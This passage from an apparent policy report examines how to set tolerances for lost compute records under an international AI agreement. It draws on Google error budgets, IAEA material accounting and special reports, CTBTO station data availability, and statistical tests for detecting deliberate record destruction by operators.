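| Copies | Yearly chance of losing all of them, if losses are independent | Chance if 5% of losses are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.050% |

The second copy reduces the risk about seventeenfold, while the third reduces the remaining risk by only 15 percent. The formula assumes the operator does not replace a lost copy until the end of the year. If it replaces copies within a week, the independent term almost disappears, and the third copy reduces the risk even less.

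Keeping the two copies further apart would be more effective than adding a third. If better separation cut the common-cause share from 5 percent to 1 percent, two copies would have a joint risk of about 0.02 percent, less than half the risk with three poorly separated copies. If the share were 30 percent, the joint risk with two copies would be about 0.3 percent.

The 5 percent is not an estimate, and it could easily be too low. At Kyoto, 4 of the 14 affected groups could not restore their files from backup. That is one incident, and some of the groups may never have had a backup, but it suggests that operators should test their backups before relying on them.

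Copies in different cities can still be lost to a common cause. Real-time copying to another city would have helped in the Daejeon fire, but it could also repeat a faulty script's deletions at the second site within seconds. To survive both a fire and a faulty script, the operator needs at least one copy stored elsewhere that the main system cannot delete.

### What is still unmeasured

An error budget requires the share of chip-hours covered by lost records, and none of these figures measures it. Backblaze counts drives, Meta counts interruptions, and the Taurus study counts files without checking that they are complete. The network taps have only been proposed, so no operating data exist for calculating how often they would fail. The common-cause share is also unknown, and the result of the calculation depends heavily on it.

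It is hard to say whether existing loss figures for ordinary logs are too high or too low for compute records. Operators of ordinary logs would probably take more care if a treaty required them to keep every entry. But a compute record is easier to lose than an ordinary log, because it has to match its hash and support a rerun.

The well-known cases are not a representative sample either, because Microsoft and Kyoto University had customers or researchers who needed the missing data. If nobody asks for a record, its loss may leave no trace.

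### A baseline trial

The parties could measure the loss rate in a trial before the agreement takes effect, alongside the tests for false alarms that Cankaya wants. The following example design covers 20 data centers run by several operators.

The trial should last at least a year. If incidents like those on Taurus happen at random, at a rate of three in thirteen months, a one-month trial has a 79 percent chance of seeing none, and a twelve-month trial has about a 6 percent chance. A year also covers seasonal heat, routine maintenance and several 90-day deletion cycles. Each operator should carry out at least one major software update and one storage migration during the trial, because both are likely causes of loss.

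An independent body would count the lost records. It could start with a table that has one entry per chip per hour, and mark each entry as complete, unusable, missing or not due. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), a system for analyzing supercomputer data, builds a similar table with a row for each machine and minute, and tracks how long each sensor has been silent. The body would compare the operator's stored records with the commitments it had received, and use power readings to check whether chips that supposedly needed no records were really switched off.

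The parties should agree on the counting rules before they start, to avoid surprises like Backblaze's removed drives. Operators should not assess their own losses. After the Daejeon fire, the data center estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, while the auditors estimated it at 351.1 billion won, though their figure includes social costs.

The independent body would also need test records whose contents it knows. It could run 500 harmless computing jobs at random times in each data center, keep its own copies of the results, and later ask for all 10,000 records back. Because the jobs contain no secrets, the body could inspect the returned records in full. The operator's storage staff should not know which jobs are tests, or they might take special care of those records.

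If ten of the 10,000 records were missing, the estimated loss rate would be 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.18 percent. That interval is valid only if the losses were independent. If one faulty script deleted all ten, the losses would amount to a single incident, and the true rate would be much less certain.

A second test would measure how many gaps the counting process misses. A small team could secretly delete some test records, damage others and switch off a few taps for an hour. If the counters found 80 of 100 planted gaps and 40 real ones, the total number of real gaps would be about 50. It could be higher, because real gaps may be harder to notice than planted ones. The test would also measure how long operators take to discover a loss.

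Salpekar and colleagues have planted faults on this scale, injecting about 1,500 failures into training jobs to test their diagnostic tool. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of cases. However, they tested whether it could find the cause of a job that had visibly stopped, and a job may keep running when a record is missing.

For every loss, the independent body would record the cause, the chip-hours affected, when the loss began, who discovered it and when, and whether a copy survived. The parties could use those entries to make a first estimate of the common-cause share.

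A trial of this size cannot measure the risk of rare disasters. If 20 data centers went a year without a destructive fire, the yearly risk at each could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a risk above 1 percent would take about 300 data-center-years without such a fire. The parties could instead run drills in which an operator disconnects its main store and tries to produce challenged records from the backup. These drills would reveal backups that do not work, although they cannot show how often fires happen.

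Operators may also try to influence the result. The parties could make honest reporting easier by agreeing not to penalize losses during the trial. But an operator that planned to cheat later could then lose records on purpose to raise the baseline and get a larger error budget. The independent body could compare operators with similar equipment and exclude unexplained outliers from the baseline. This would not help if most operators exaggerated their losses, so the trial should include some data centers that the agreement will not cover and whose owners gain nothing from a high baseline.

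## Setting the number and size of losses to be tolerated

Once a trial has shown how often honest operators lose records, the parties have to use that estimate to set a limit on losses. The term "error budget" comes from software companies, which set similar limits on failures of their own services.

### Error budgets at Google

Google uses error budgets in site reliability engineering, its method of keeping large online services running. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk about Google's practice, credits the method's founder, Ben Treynor Sloss, with the insight that 100 percent is the wrong reliability target. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, this is because one further improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and users may not notice it. Someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time cannot tell a service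 that works 99.99 percent of the time from one that works 99.999 percent.

The budget works as follows:

1. The managers of a product set a reliability target for the quarter, for example that 99.999 percent of requests should succeed.
2. The remaining 0.001 percent is the error budget.
3. A monitoring system that neither team controls counts the failures. A fault that makes 0.0002 percent of the quarter's requests fail uses up 20 percent of the budget.
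4. While some budget remains, developers may release new versions. If they use it up, releases stop for a time and engineers work on reliability instead.

Google introduced the error budget to settle a standing dispute between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Without an agreed number, the outcome depends on who negotiates better. An operator and a verifier arguing over a missing file would be in a similar position. Google also counts failures against the budget no matter who caused them, including network outages that the developers could not have prevented, which fits a definition of loss that ignores the cause.

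Google encourages teams to use their error budgets because it regards a service that far exceeds its target as a missed chance to add features. But nobody at Google gains when a request fails, whereas an operator that wants to hide a training run gains when a record that would reveal it disappears. An AI agreement should therefore not entitle the operator to use up whatever remains of its allowance.

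### What to count and over what period

Google mostly counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because a service that runs worldwide is nearly always working somewhere. A 99.99 percent target allows 250 failures in a day of 2.5 million requests. Similarly, some of a large data center's logging is probably broken at any given moment, which is another reason to measure losses in chip-hours rather than log downtime.

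The parties need to count incidents as well as measure how much computing the lost records covered. The count shows whether an operator loses records unusually often, and the amount of computing limits what the losses could hide. An operator with too many incidents would be tempted to report several losses as one, so the agreement needs a rule for combining them, such as treating losses as one incident only if they have the same cause and begin within three days of each other.

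If the budget resets every January, an operator can use one year's allowance in December and the next year's a few weeks later. A rolling 12-month total prevents this. Google sets most of its targets by the quarter but checks progress weekly or even daily, and a verifier could likewise update the rolling total every week.

Some records should have a stricter loss limit than others. Google offers its internal teams storage at different levels of reliability, so a team can keep data needed to protect users' privacy in a more reliable system and optional data in a cheaper one. Model weights and manifests belong in the more reliable storage because many other compute records depend on them.

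Disasters need a separate allowance, because a routine budget large enough to cover them would be too loose to limit ordinary losses. For example, a fire that destroyed 90 days of records at a site with 100,000 chips would remove the evidence for 216 million chip-hours.

The parties could instead limit how many disasters they accept as ordinary bad luck. If each site has a 1 percent chance of a destructive event every year, a country with 50 sites would have one every two years on average, and a 1.4 percent chance of three or more in the same year. Even if the parties leave a fire out of the routine count, the verifier would still need to account for the missing computing with other evidence of what the chips did, such as power readings stored elsewhere.

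### How many losses should raise an alarm

Suppose the trial finds that an honest data center has four routine losses a year on average. By chance, it will have more in some years. If the incidents are independent and happen at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* losses in a year is

*P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!*

The probability of ten or more losses is about 0.8 percent. A verifier that raises an alarm at ten losses would therefore raise about 0.4 false alarms a year across 50 honest data centers, or two every five years.

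Now suppose that an operator deliberately destroys as many records as it loses by accident, so that the average rises to eight a year. The count reaches ten in only 28 percent of years. A lower threshold would detect more cheating, but at the cost of more false alarms:

| Alarm at | False alarms per site per year | False alarms per year over 50 sites | Chance of an alarm if losses double | Chance if losses triple |
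|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 losses | 5.1% | 2.6 | 55% | 91% |
| 10 losses | 0.8% | 0.4 | 28% | 76% |
| 12 losses | 0.09% | 0.05 | 11% | 54% |

These false-alarm rates hold only if every site has the same average. Suppose half of the 50 sites average two losses a year and the other half, perhaps because of older equipment, average six. The overall average is still four, but an alarm set at ten losses would now produce about 2.1 false alarms a year instead of 0.4, nearly all of them at the sites that average six. The parties could give each type of site its own baseline if the trial included enough sites of each type.

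Counting losses by country makes widespread cheating easier to detect, which matters because Cankaya's worst-case operator could spread its deliberate losses thinly across the whole country. A country with 50 sites that each average four losses a year would expect 200 in total. An alarm set at 235 would have about a 0.9 percent chance of a false alarm, and it would detect a 25 percent rise across all the sites more than 80 percent of the time. But if losses doubled at a single site, the expected national total would rise only from 200 to 204, which nobody would notice. An agreement therefore needs limits for each site as well as for the country.

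### How much computing an allowance could hide

A limit of 1 percent on lost records sounds strict. Consider a data center with 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. In a year it performs

*100,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 3.16×10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3×10²⁷ operations.*

One percent of this is about 1.3×10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which triggers extra duties for the developer but not a ban. An operator that stayed within its 1 percent allowance could therefore have trained a model above the EU threshold without leaving a record.

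The same percentage means something quite different at a smaller or larger site:

| Chips at the site | Operations in a year | A 1% allowance | Share of records that would cover 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3×10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁴ | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 1.3×10²⁵ | 0.79% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3×10²⁸ | 1.3×10²⁶ | 0.079% |

The parties should state the budget as a number of operations, derived from the size of the training run they want to prevent. A budget set as a percentage would let the amount of hidden computing grow with every new building, and one set in chip-hours would let it grow with every faster generation of chips.

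These figures assume the worst about how the unrecorded time was used. Most lost records would have covered ordinary work, and scattered gaps of a few minutes would be awkward to use for training, which needs many chips working together. However, training can stop and resume from a checkpoint, so the verifier cannot assume that separate gaps are harmless. The figures may also be too low, because they assume a working speed of 4×10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chip's theoretical maximum were 10¹⁵, a cheat with well-tuned software could get closer to it and hide up to 3.2×10²⁵ operations in 1 percent of the site's time. It would be safer to convert lost chip-hours to operations at the maximum speed.

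Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and the parties want a whole country's routine losses in any 12 months to cover no more than a tenth of that. The national budget is then 10²⁴ operations, or about 690,000 chip-hours at the working speed. The six-hour tap failure described earlier left 3,000 chip-hours unrecorded, or 4.3×10²¹ operations. A country could have 200 such failures a year, the expected number for 50 sites, and stay within its budget. But the 2-megabyte scheduler log described earlier covered 7.2 million chip-hours. Losing that one file, with no other record of the same work, would use about ten times the national budget.

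The limit also has to cover the whole country because computing can move between sites. If each of 50 sites had its own budget of 10²⁴ operations, together they could hide 5×10²⁵. An operator could train at one site until it used up the allowance there, then copy the checkpoint to the next.

Honest operators may not be able to meet a budget set this way. A budget of 10²⁴ operations is 0.08 percent of a year's computing at a single site with 100,000 chips. If 50 sites of that size shared it, they could lose records of only 0.0016 percent of their computing. By comparison, the Taurus supercomputer was missing 3 percent of its daily log files. If measured losses exceed what the parties can safely tolerate, raising the tolerance would defeat the purpose of the agreement. Operators would instead have to keep more independent copies, or separate records of the same work, so that an accident rarely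 leaves any computing unexplained.

### Material unaccounted for in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with a similar problem at plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid. It compares what should be there with what inspectors measure, and calls the difference material unaccounted for:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.*

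If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and ends with 104, then 6 kilograms are unaccounted for. This can happen without theft because all four figures contain measurement error, which can even make the difference negative. The IAEA therefore compares the difference with the error expected from good measurements, which is about 1 percent (one standard deviation) for plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel and 0.3 percent for those that make uranium fuel.

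The IAEA plans for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm chance below 5 percent, according to its inspection guide (IAEA, 1985). The amount it wants to detect is a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

Suppose the plant's measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 kilograms, or 1 percent of the 800 it received. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, inspectors would raise an alarm when the measured difference exceeded about 13 kilograms, or 1.645 standard deviations. If someone removed 8 kilograms, they would raise an alarm only about 26 percent of the time. They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached 26 kilograms, more than three significant quantities.

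An AI agreement that allowed 1 percent of records to be lost would have the same weakness as a nuclear rule that allowed 1 percent of a plant's throughput to go missing. As a plant grows, 1 percent becomes more kilograms, but a bomb needs no more plutonium than before. The IAEA starts instead from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and asks whether its methods can detect the loss of that much. Sometimes they cannot, so it sets a less demanding goal for some plants. The 1985 guide reported that a goal of one significant quantity or less was feasible at most plants of this type then operating. It added that even a looser goal leaves some chance of detecting a smaller diversion.

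The IAEA also ties the timing of its checks to how quickly a state could use the material. A state would need an estimated 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts, and about a year if it started from natural uranium. The agency's targets for timely detection ranged from up to four weeks for unirradiated plutonium to 12 months for natural uranium. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could together complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in less than three days, so a verifier that checked the budget once a year would usually be far too late.

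The IAEA's planning values are hard to reach with counts of lost records. A verifier would have to add up four years of losses at the site and raise an alarm at 24 to detect a doubling from four losses a year to eight with about 94 percent probability while keeping false alarms below 4 percent. The IAEA can accept a false-alarm rate of almost 5 percent because an alarm only starts an inquiry. It found that anomalies are generally caused by innocent recording or measurement errors, and follow-up work brings the final rate of false alarms far below 5 percent.

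The comparison with plutonium is imperfect because missing plutonium might be in a bomb, while a lost record might merely have covered forbidden work. A lost record also leaves a gap that the verifier can locate, whereas measurement error can hide a diversion of plutonium even when every document is in order. Separately, the IAEA sets limits for each plant, and a state must report losses that exceed them.

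### Missing data from test-ban stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes closer to having an error budget, because it limits how much data can be missing. The preparatory body for the treaty's organization, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that listens for nuclear explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases.

CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) requires primary seismic, hydroacoustic (underwater sound) and infrasound (low-frequency sound) stations to deliver at least 98 percent of their data over a year, which leaves 2 percent for accidents. At least 97 percent must arrive on time, meaning within five minutes of recording (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, in *CTBTO*). Stations store at least seven days of data so they can send it after a communications failure. Radionuclide stations, which sample the air, must deliver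 95 percent and may be out of action for no more than seven days in a row and 15 days a year.

Most of the network does not meet these requirements. The following table combines figures for 2014 from Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues (2015), in *Operation of International Monitoring System Network*, with those for 2024 from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025):

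| Type of station | Required | Delivered in 2014 | Delivered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.70% | 87.82% |
| Infrasound | 98% | 97.68% | 97.54% |
| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 88.78% | 84.52% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98%, or 90% for stations that already existed | 86.07% | 84.14% |
| Radionuclide particles | 95% | 83.01% | 95.53% |
| Radioactive noble gases | 95% | 75.06% | 87.32% |

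In 2024 only the stations that sample radioactive particles reached their target on average. The primary seismic stations were missing about 12 percent of their data, six times the 2 percent they are allowed. The treaty has not entered into force, so no country violates it by falling short. But if an AI agreement copied the 98 percent figure and treated every shortfall as suspicious, much of its membership might face accusations in the first year.

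The test-ban network can also tolerate gaps better than a store of compute records could, because several stations may detect the same explosion. The 1997 requirements included checking whether every station that should have detected an event did so. A training run may leave no trace outside the data center, so a verifier often has no second source to check.

The network's availability figures also depend on the counting rules. Nikolova and colleagues explain that since 2013 the CTBTO has not counted seismic, hydroacoustic or infrasound data as available if the sensor supplies no input or the signal never changes. An equivalent rule for compute records would not count a log as available if it arrived on time but contained nothing a verifier could use.

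Exclusions can also turn a missed target into a met one. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a target of 99.5 percent availability for the communications network that carries the data, measured over a rolling 12 months. The network achieved 96.6 percent in 2025. The CTBTO attributed most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, and availability without those stations was 99.60 percent. Both figures are useful, since the contractor that runs the network may not be to blame for a power cut at a station, but the choice between them decides whether the contractor met the target. In an AI agreement, the parties should settle which outages to exclude before they see anyone's results.

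### If the operator spends the allowance on purpose

An operator allowed to lose ten records will be tempted to lose the ten it least wants to show. The size limit is the main protection against this. An operator gains little by using up its allowance if the parties set the budget so that the tolerated losses together could not hide a forbidden training run, even if every loss was deliberate. This protection is weaker for forbidden uses that need little computing, and it depends on the verifier correctly estimating how much computing each loss covered. Statistical tests can add further protection.

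#### Small increases over a long time

A yearly limit cannot detect an operator that stays just below it every year. A cumulative-sum test can, because it carries small excesses forward. After each quarter, the verifier adds the number of losses to a running total and subtracts a fixed reference value. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero:

*new total = max(0, old total + losses − reference value).*

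For a site that averages one loss a quarter, a reference value of 1.5 lies halfway between the normal rate and a doubled one. In an honest operator's case the total usually falls back to zero. If losses double, it rises by about 0.5 a quarter. Suppose the verifier raises an alarm at 6, and an operator starts destroying records at the beginning of the second year:

| Year | Losses in each quarter | Yearly count | Running total after each quarter |
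|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 9 | 0.5, 1, 2.5, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 9 | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 6 |

The count over any four consecutive quarters stays below ten, so the yearly limit raises no alarm. But the cumulative-sum test raises one at the end of the third year.

With these settings, an honest site would have a false alarm about once in 150 years, so 50 such sites would together have one about every three years. If losses double, the test takes nearly three years on average to raise an alarm, compared with about three and a half for a yearly limit of ten. The improvement is modest because four incidents a year provide little information. If the extra losses are deliberate, the operator will typically have destroyed about 11 records by the time of the alarm. If each record covered 3,000 chip-hours, their loss could hide 4.8×10²² operations, far below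 10²⁵. If each covered a million chip-hours, it could hide 1.6×10²⁵.

The test would miss deliberate destruction by an operator with unusually good storage. An operator that loses only one record a year by accident can destroy three more and still look average. A baseline for each site would help only if the operator had not hidden its true loss rate during the trial. An operator can also calculate the running total itself and stop destroying records whenever it gets close to 6.

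#### Many losses at once

The cumulative-sum test is also slow to react to a burst. Four losses in one quarter would raise the total from zero to only 2.5, even if all four happened in the same week. A limit on losses within a short period covers this case. The test-ban rule that a station may be silent for no more than seven days in a row is a precedent. Without it, the yearly requirement of 95 percent availability would allow a station to be silent for 18 days in a row.

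Three or more losses in a calendar month would be a poor trigger, because 50 honest sites averaging four losses a year each would together produce about three false alarms a year. Raising the trigger to four losses reduces this to about one every four years. The parties should also limit the amount of computing lost in any 30 days. With a national budget of 10²⁴ operations a year, they might cap the 30-day loss at a quarter of that budget, or about 174,000 chip-hours.

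Honest losses often occur in clusters. Combining losses with the same cause would prevent some false alarms, but it would also help an operator that staged a single large accident, so the monthly limit on computing has to cover that case. Neither limit would detect a training run that an operator divided into small pieces and spread over the year.

#### Losses at sensitive times

Even a few losses can be suspicious if they happen at a convenient time for the party losing the records. On August 8, 2019, a deadly explosion at a Russian military test site released radiation. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reported that two monitoring stations in European Russia stopped sending data to the CTBTO after that day, and two more in Siberia stopped after August 13. By August 20, the Siberian stations were working again, but the other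 two were still disconnected.

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", according to The Moscow Times (2019), and a deputy foreign minister noted that sending the data was voluntary. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, a research institute in California, told the German broadcaster DW that Russia apparently did not want others to learn about a radiation release (*What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*). The published facts are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

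The two Siberian stations were silent for at most about a week, and only the timing made their silence suspicious. If they had no other outages that year, they would have met the 95 percent requirement, the 15-day limit and the seven-day limit.

A verifier could test whether losses cluster in sensitive periods by listing those periods in advance. They might include the days between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival, or the weeks when a site's power use is close to its maximum. Suppose these periods make up 10 percent of the year and a site has six losses. If the losses happen at random times, the probability that three or more fall within sensitive periods is 1.6 percent.

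That calculation assumes that accidents are no more likely in sensitive periods than at other times. But chips and disks may fail more often under heavy load, and engineers may change software just before a large job. If accidents are twice as likely on sensitive days, the probability rises from 1.6 to 7.8 percent, and the same three losses become much weaker evidence. A trial could measure this effect if the independent body recorded how busy each site was when a loss began.

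The verifier must also avoid choosing the periods after seeing the losses. If it tried 20 unrelated definitions of a sensitive period, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent pattern at an honest site. Fixing the list of periods in advance prevents this, but an operator that knows the list can destroy records on other days. The verifier could give the operator a hash of the list at the start of the year and reveal the list at the end, so the operator would not know which days to avoid.

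The timing of losses is also of little use when there are few of them. Each loss has a 10 percent chance of falling within a sensitive period, so 50 honest sites with four losses a year each would together have about 20 such losses a year. The test would also miss a secret training run carried out when the verifier had no reason to be suspicious.

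## When a loss must be reported: the IAEA's special reports

An error budget works only if the verifier hears about the losses that count against it. The IAEA has had rules on reporting lost nuclear material since 1972, when it published *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. This is the model for the inspection agreements that states sign under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 68 requires a state to send the IAEA a special report "without delay" in two cases:

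- An unusual incident leads the state to believe that there is, or may have been, a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit.
- The containment around the material has changed unexpectedly, so that someone could now remove material without authorization.

In the first case, it is enough for the state to believe that a loss may have happened, and in the second, that someone could have caused one. Neither case requires proof that anything is gone. Under paragraph 97, a significant delay in a shipment between countries can also be reason enough for a special report.

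### Routine reports and special reports

The agreed limits differ from plant to plant. The IAEA and the state can write them into a facility attachment, a document that applies the agreement to one plant. In its reporting guide for governments, the IAEA (2016) explains that the limits for accidental losses depend on the plant's characteristics, throughput and processes.

The state reports a loss within the limits in an inventory change report, the regular statement of what entered and left a plant's stock. It must send the report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened or was discovered, so the IAEA might not learn of a small loss on March 1 until April 30. The state includes a short written explanation of the entry, called a concise note.

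The standard forms in the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* have a code for accidental loss, which is the irretrievable and inadvertent loss of a known quantity of material in an operational accident. Material unaccounted for, by contrast, appears only as a difference between measurements. States must number the reports for each accounting area consecutively, so the IAEA can tell if one is missing.

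A state must send the IAEA a special report when a loss exceeds the facility's limit. It must also record smaller losses in its accounts, so the limit determines how quickly the IAEA learns of a loss. This reporting limit serves a different purpose from an error budget. A state that exceeds the limit has not broken the agreement, provided it reports the loss.

### The 72-hour deadline

INFCIRC/153 does not say how long "without delay" is. The IAEA's guide gives 72 hours, but with two different starting points. In an overview near the beginning, the 72 hours run from the event, while in the detailed section on special reports they run from its discovery. The guide has no legal force, so neither version settles what "without delay" means.

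For lost logs, it could make a large difference whether the deadline is counted from the event or from its detection. Microsoft's 2024 logging fault began late on September 2 and was detected on September 5, so a deadline counted from the event would have left less than a day to report it. In the Azure incident, a customer reported the problem after more than four days, when that deadline would already have passed.

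If the reporting deadline ran from the loss itself, some honest operators would therefore miss it before they knew anything was wrong. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it rewards an operator for not looking, and usually only the operator knows when it first noticed a loss. An agreement could reduce this problem by counting from discovery and requiring operators to check their records regularly.

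### What the state must report

A special report on lost material should contain:

- an estimate of the amount lost
- the circumstances, including when the operator discovered or established the loss
- the causes, and what the operator learned from analyzing them
- the changes it has made to prevent another loss

A state can probably supply the first two items within three days, but finding the cause may take much longer. The guide allows for a telephone call or message before the official report. After the report, the IAEA can ask for more detail under paragraph 69 of INFCIRC/153. If the state cannot answer quickly, the guide advises it to acknowledge the request and estimate how long it will need.

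A broken IAEA seal is another common reason for a special report. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment so that they can see whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. While a seal is intact, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning that it can still vouch for what it measured earlier. The guide has a separate list for broken seals:

- when the seal broke, and where, if the material was being moved
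- why it broke, for example because a worker cut it by mistake, handling tore it off, or it wore out
- what the state did at once to help the IAEA recover its knowledge of the material
- what will change to protect seals in future

The third item has no counterpart in the list for lost material. The national authority might attach its own seal to prevent further changes, or have the material moved to an area that the IAEA already monitors. The guide calls for immediate notice of a broken seal because prompt notice makes recovery easier.

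### Investigations and special inspections

A plant must also investigate losses too small for a special report. Paragraph 58(d) requires its operating records to describe what it did to find the cause and size of any accidental or unmeasured loss. Paragraph 53 requires the plant to keep its records for at least five years, so an inspector can ask about a two-year-old loss and see how the staff investigated it.

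Paragraph 73 allows the IAEA to carry out a special inspection to verify a special report, or when it considers the information from a state inadequate. On a routine inspection, IAEA staff have access only to agreed points in the plant and to its records. A special inspection adds to the routine number of inspection days, gives access to further information or places, or does both.

Paragraph 77 requires the state and the IAEA to consult at once before an inspection, and the additional access needs the state's agreement. If they cannot agree, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to a panel of three arbitrators. When the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators.

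This could discourage a state from reporting, since a special report gives the IAEA a reason to look more closely. But the IAEA can seek the same kind of inspection if it finds the state's information inadequate, so not reporting offers only limited protection. Under paragraph 81, the IAEA also considers how promptly a state reports when deciding the frequency and intensity of routine inspections. A state that reports late may therefore face more routine inspections, up to a maximum set by the agreement. INFCIRC/153 contains no specific penalty for a late special report and no promise of leniency for a prompt one.

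### A missing plutonium source

The IAEA's guide describes a case in an unnamed country, where a plant operator had a small plutonium source inside an instrument for measuring soil moisture. While taking stock of its nuclear material the day before inspectors were due to verify the inventory, the operator told the national authority that the source was missing. The state filed a special report and also listed the loss in its inventory change report, giving the weight of plutonium-239 as 0.0 grams.

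The operator cooperated and searched for the source and its documents. The documents showed that in earlier yearly counts the staff had confirmed that the instrument was there but had not checked the source inside, because the instrument was hard to open. The source could have gone missing at any time since someone last saw it, so the state could not have met a deadline counted from the loss.

A data center operator could make the same mistake by checking that a file exists but not that its contents still match the hash. The study of the Taurus supercomputer counted log files this way.

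The timing is also awkward because the operator reported the loss only a day before the inspectors' visit. An AI agreement would need to state whether a notice still counts as a self-report if the verifier has already announced an inspection.

In another of the guide's examples, a state sent a special report after finding a plutonium source that weighed 0.059 grams. The IAEA comments that an inventory change report with a concise note would have been sufficient. The state might have avoided the matter altogether by asking for an exemption, which INFCIRC/153 allows for gram quantities used as sensors in instruments. States evidently do not always know which kind of report to send, which is a reason to express the limit for compute records as a single number.

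### How national law passes on the duty

INFCIRC/153 binds states, but plant staff are usually the first to notice a loss, so national law has to make the operator tell the government. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *§ 75.36 Special reports* does this for license holders whose facilities are under IAEA safeguards. They must telephone the commission immediately if they lose more material than their license conditions allow for, or if an unexpected change in containment makes unauthorized removal possible. License holders covered by a separate safeguards agreement for US territories in the Caribbean must report a loss of any amount.

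An earlier version of the NRC's wording required a call about the "possibility of loss" above the limits, while the current one applies if "there is a loss". Read literally, the current wording does not require a call from a license holder that only suspects a loss, unless its license requires one or the containment has also changed. That is narrower than paragraph 68, which covers losses that may have happened. The broader wording is better for compute records, because an operator that cannot find a month of logs may spend weeks hoping they will turn up in a backup, and under the narrower rule it could argue that it did not yet know of a loss.

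The IAEA's guide cites a stricter decree from an unnamed country. Organizations there must report in writing if they find any loss or gain of nuclear material, if they have good reason to suspect an accidental loss, or if an accident affects their ability to control the material. The national authority receives more reports than it has to pass on, which should help it notice when several small losses have a common cause.

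An AI agreement between governments could work the same way, with companies reporting to a national authority that notifies the verifier. The deadline would have to leave time for both steps. National law would add little protection against Cankaya's worst-case operator, because in that case the government and the companies are working together.

### How often states file, and what happens if they do not

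According to the IAEA's guide, states send special reports and clarifications "relatively infrequently", and there appears to be no public count. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep most of what it learns from states confidential. The agency may publish summaries only if its Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Reports that lead to a quick and satisfactory answer therefore tend to stay private. In the best-known recent case, the IAEA never received the report.

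When Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear materials. The IAEA's director general replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility, according to the IAEA (2025).

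The IAEA later asked for a special report on Iran's enriched uranium and called the report "indispensable" in a confidential document, according to Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025). Iran had agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to provide a report. On November 7, the IAEA reminded Iran that it had to do so "without delay" (IAEA, 2026). Later that month, the IAEA's Board passed a resolution on the issue, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

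In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that threats and acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported that by June the IAEA had gone nearly a year without verifying the uranium, and that the agency wrote it had lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the affected sites. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

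In November 2026, 17 months after the attacks, the IAEA still had no information from Iran about its declared material and facilities, apart from the Bushehr power plant. It could not rule out that the material had been diverted. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian outlet's publication of the IAEA report, points out that this does not prove a diversion. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed.

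The duty to report gave the IAEA a clear legal complaint, since Iran owed the information whether or not it had diverted any nuclear material. But the IAEA could not force Iran to file the report. We can learn little from the case about ordinary accidents, and the IAEA calls the situation unprecedented.

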